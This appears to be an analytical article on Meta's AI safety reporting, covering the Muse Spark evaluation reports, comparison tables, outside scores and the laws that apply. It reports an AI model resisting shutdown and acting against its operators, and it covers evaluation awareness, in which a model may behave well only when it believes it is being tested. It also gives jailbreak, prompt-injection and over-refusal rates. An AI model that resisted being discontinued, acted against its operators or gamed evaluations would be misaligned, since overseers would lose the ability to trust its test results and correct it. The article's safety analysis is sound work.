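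Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after its first framework. In a few paragraphs on severe risks in the model card, Meta described testing the models for risks involving weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It gave no scores for these tests and did not rate the models on its framework's scale. Outsiders could download Llama 4 and run their own tests, but they had almost no results from Meta to compare them with.

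Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is very different. Meta compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on dozens of tests, and published the results of those where Muse Spark did worst. The report is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. Meta's launch-day post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), refers to the report as if it already existed, so there may have been an earlier version.

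Meta's most serious finding concerned chemical and biological weapons. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would help someone carry out one of the threat scenarios, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk". It then trained the model to refuse dangerous questions and added systems to detect people who kept asking and to monitor users over longer periods. With these safeguards, the product refused 98 percent of requests on one biology test, compared with 95.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4 percent for GPT-5.4. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model.

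The cyber rating was "moderate or lower" from the beginning, largely because Muse Spark was not very good at hacking. It solved 65.4 percent of the challenges on Cybench, a public test, while Anthropic had reported 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set.

On loss of control, Meta concluded that Muse Spark lacked the skills to escape supervision. The model struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing its assigned task noticeably worse. But it did worse than competing models on Agentic Misalignment, which uses staged situations to test whether a model will act against its operators. Muse Spark scored 47.7 (lower is better), while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta also reported signs of self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued, which it judged acceptable for now.

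### What Apollo Research found

Meta brought in outside testers, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models. Apollo found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed, meaning that the model often recognized it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, a good score is weak evidence of how it will treat real users.

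Meta investigated this and found that awareness had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities or were used in the launch decision. Most relied on publicly available material, which the model may have seen in training. On Meta's own tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned that it might be in a test. But Meta conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently clever model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone could not rule this out.

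An external team of human testers also found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes PropensityBench, a test developed under the University of Maryland's leadership that puts models under simulated pressure. Meta's own scientists ran the test, so although using an outside test guards against a company designing an easy one, the company was still evaluating its own model.

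In Muse Spark's "Contemplating" mode, several agents work on a problem together. Meta covered this mode in a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, and gave it the same risk ratings as the ordinary model.

### Version 1.1

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day Meta released the model. It compares version 1.1 with the first Muse Spark, here called 1.0, and with newer rivals. All figures below are percentages, and lower is better in the last four rows.

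| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Tasks on flaws in real software completed (CyberGym) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| Successful jailbreaks (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Successful prompt injections (AgentDojo) | 11.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Acting against operators (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
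| Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The model had become much better at hacking in three months, and Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" for cyberattacks before safeguards. Meta also reported large gains in nearly every kind of resistance to misuse. If those gains are real, version 1.1 caught up with its rivals faster on safety than on hacking.

The fall from 47.7 to 1.1 on Agentic Misalignment is a little suspicious. Meta may have trained the model to behave better, or the model may have become better at recognizing a well-known test. Apollo's finding about the previous version makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

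Meta's baseline figures also changed between reports. In April it reported that 44.6 percent of StrongREJECT v2 attacks succeeded against the first Muse Spark, but in July it gave 25.2 percent for the same model. The model's score on a test of biological design tools also changed, from 46.2 to 39.2. Meta probably altered the tests or how it ran them, which is normal, but comparing the old jailbreak figure from the April report with the new one from the July report would exaggerate the improvement.

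Meta withheld some details of its chemical and biological safeguards so that attackers could not use those details. This is reasonable, but the final rating depends on the safeguards, so outsiders cannot fully verify it.

### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta released the closed model Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, and the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15. It published a model card for each and said that full evaluation reports would be available "soon", with additional safety evaluations in the one for Muse Wonder. It is unconfirmed whether either report, or comparable ones for Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, had appeared by early December. The April framework set no deadline beyond "timely", but in July Meta had finished a report by the day of the model's release.

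A full report would help most for Muse Spark Open. Before applying safeguards, Meta could not rule out high risk in two areas for version 1.1, and several of the safeguards it described work only on a service Meta controls. For example, Meta cannot watch for suspicious patterns among people who run a downloaded copy. Muse Spark Open comes from a later version than 1.1, so readers would want to know how Meta reduced the risk without those controls.

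Meta said in its release post that the extra safety training had produced strong safeguards across the risks it measured, that the model met the thresholds for release, and that the model card contained detailed results. A full report could show how the model held up when testers tried to remove its refusals. Outsiders can also run that test themselves, which they could not do with April's Muse Spark, although it was far better documented.

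More is known about the Muse Wonder card. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that, without safeguards, Meta again could not rule out high risk from chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas. It acknowledged biased answers, mistakes in long chains of reasoning and poor spatial understanding, and advised users to have a person confirm any irreversible action. Meta also called Muse Wonder "our most aligned model to date", a claim outsiders will find hard to judge until the full report is published.

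Kitson criticized Meta for giving no performance data on Muse Wonder. This seems mistaken, because Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares the model with other leading models and links to the model card for details. According to the same post, Muse Wonder builds on a larger base model than Muse Spark 1.3. It is therefore probably a new model trained from scratch, the kind of release for which Meta promised a preparedness report in April.

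### The delayed agent

According to Forkast, Meta also delayed a consumer AI agent that it had planned to release in April 2026. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, said the company did so to improve security. The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* described an extensive effort to make what appears to be the same agent safe. Zuckerberg had said that agents would soon help people with their health, relationships and finances.

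An agent like this would have access to private data, read messages from strangers and act on the user's behalf, a combination Meta warns against in its own Agents Rule of Two. Meta's test results suggest it had good reason to wait. In April, prompt injections in AgentDojo tests succeeded against Muse Spark 11.7 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta described these tests as a baseline for future products, since its assistant could not yet connect to a user's other accounts. By July the rate had fallen below 1 percent.

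Forkast also reported that technical and security incidents inside Meta had risen 40 percent in a year, so unreliability may have contributed to the delay. In either case, the delay is evidence of caution more than openness. It is unconfirmed which tests the agent had to pass before its release, or whether Meta published the results separately.

### Outside scores

Three groups have scored Meta's disclosures or safety practices, and they measure different things.

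The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 facts it discloses about a model, so a company could score well by disclosing the facts about a dangerous model. Meta's low score in 2025 predates the Muse reports.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, relies more on judgment for its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts reviews evidence about each company and gives letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Meta received a D in the December 2025 edition, which was also published too early to consider the Muse reports or the 2026 framework. Any later grade for Meta is unconfirmed.

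AIAL, a Dublin group, is the only one of the three known to have scored a Muse document, Meta's summary of Muse Spark's training data. It rates six qualities, including clarity, completeness and how easily people can find and use the information, and combines them into marks for transparency and usefulness. It gave Meta's presentation of the summary, not its contents, 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness. The scores do not cover safety testing.

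### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, three months before Muse Spark, makes some of this reporting compulsory. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send summaries of the risks from using models internally to the state. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

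Meta's April framework matches these duties closely. It includes annual reviews, reports to the authorities on internal use, protection for whistleblowers, and an explanation whenever Meta removes trade secrets from a report. The new risk area also matches the law, which counts a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. Meta may have wanted to make all these changes anyway, but the law is enough to explain many of them. It cannot explain the first framework, which Meta published before California passed the law.

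The training-data summary calls for similar caution, because the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish one. As Constantin noted, the exemption for open-source models covers only part of the relevant article. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them and report serious incidents, though mainly to the authorities rather than the public. In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how companies can comply. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires companies to publish frameworks and report serious incidents quickly, does not take effect until January 2027.

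Meta chose to publish a report of more than 150 pages, to compare its model unfavorably with Claude, and to include the 47.7 on Agentic Misalignment, none of which these laws required. Those choices are better evidence of openness than having a framework. The October model cards may well have been enough to satisfy California law, which requires only summaries, in which case the full reports that Meta promised for "soon" were voluntary.
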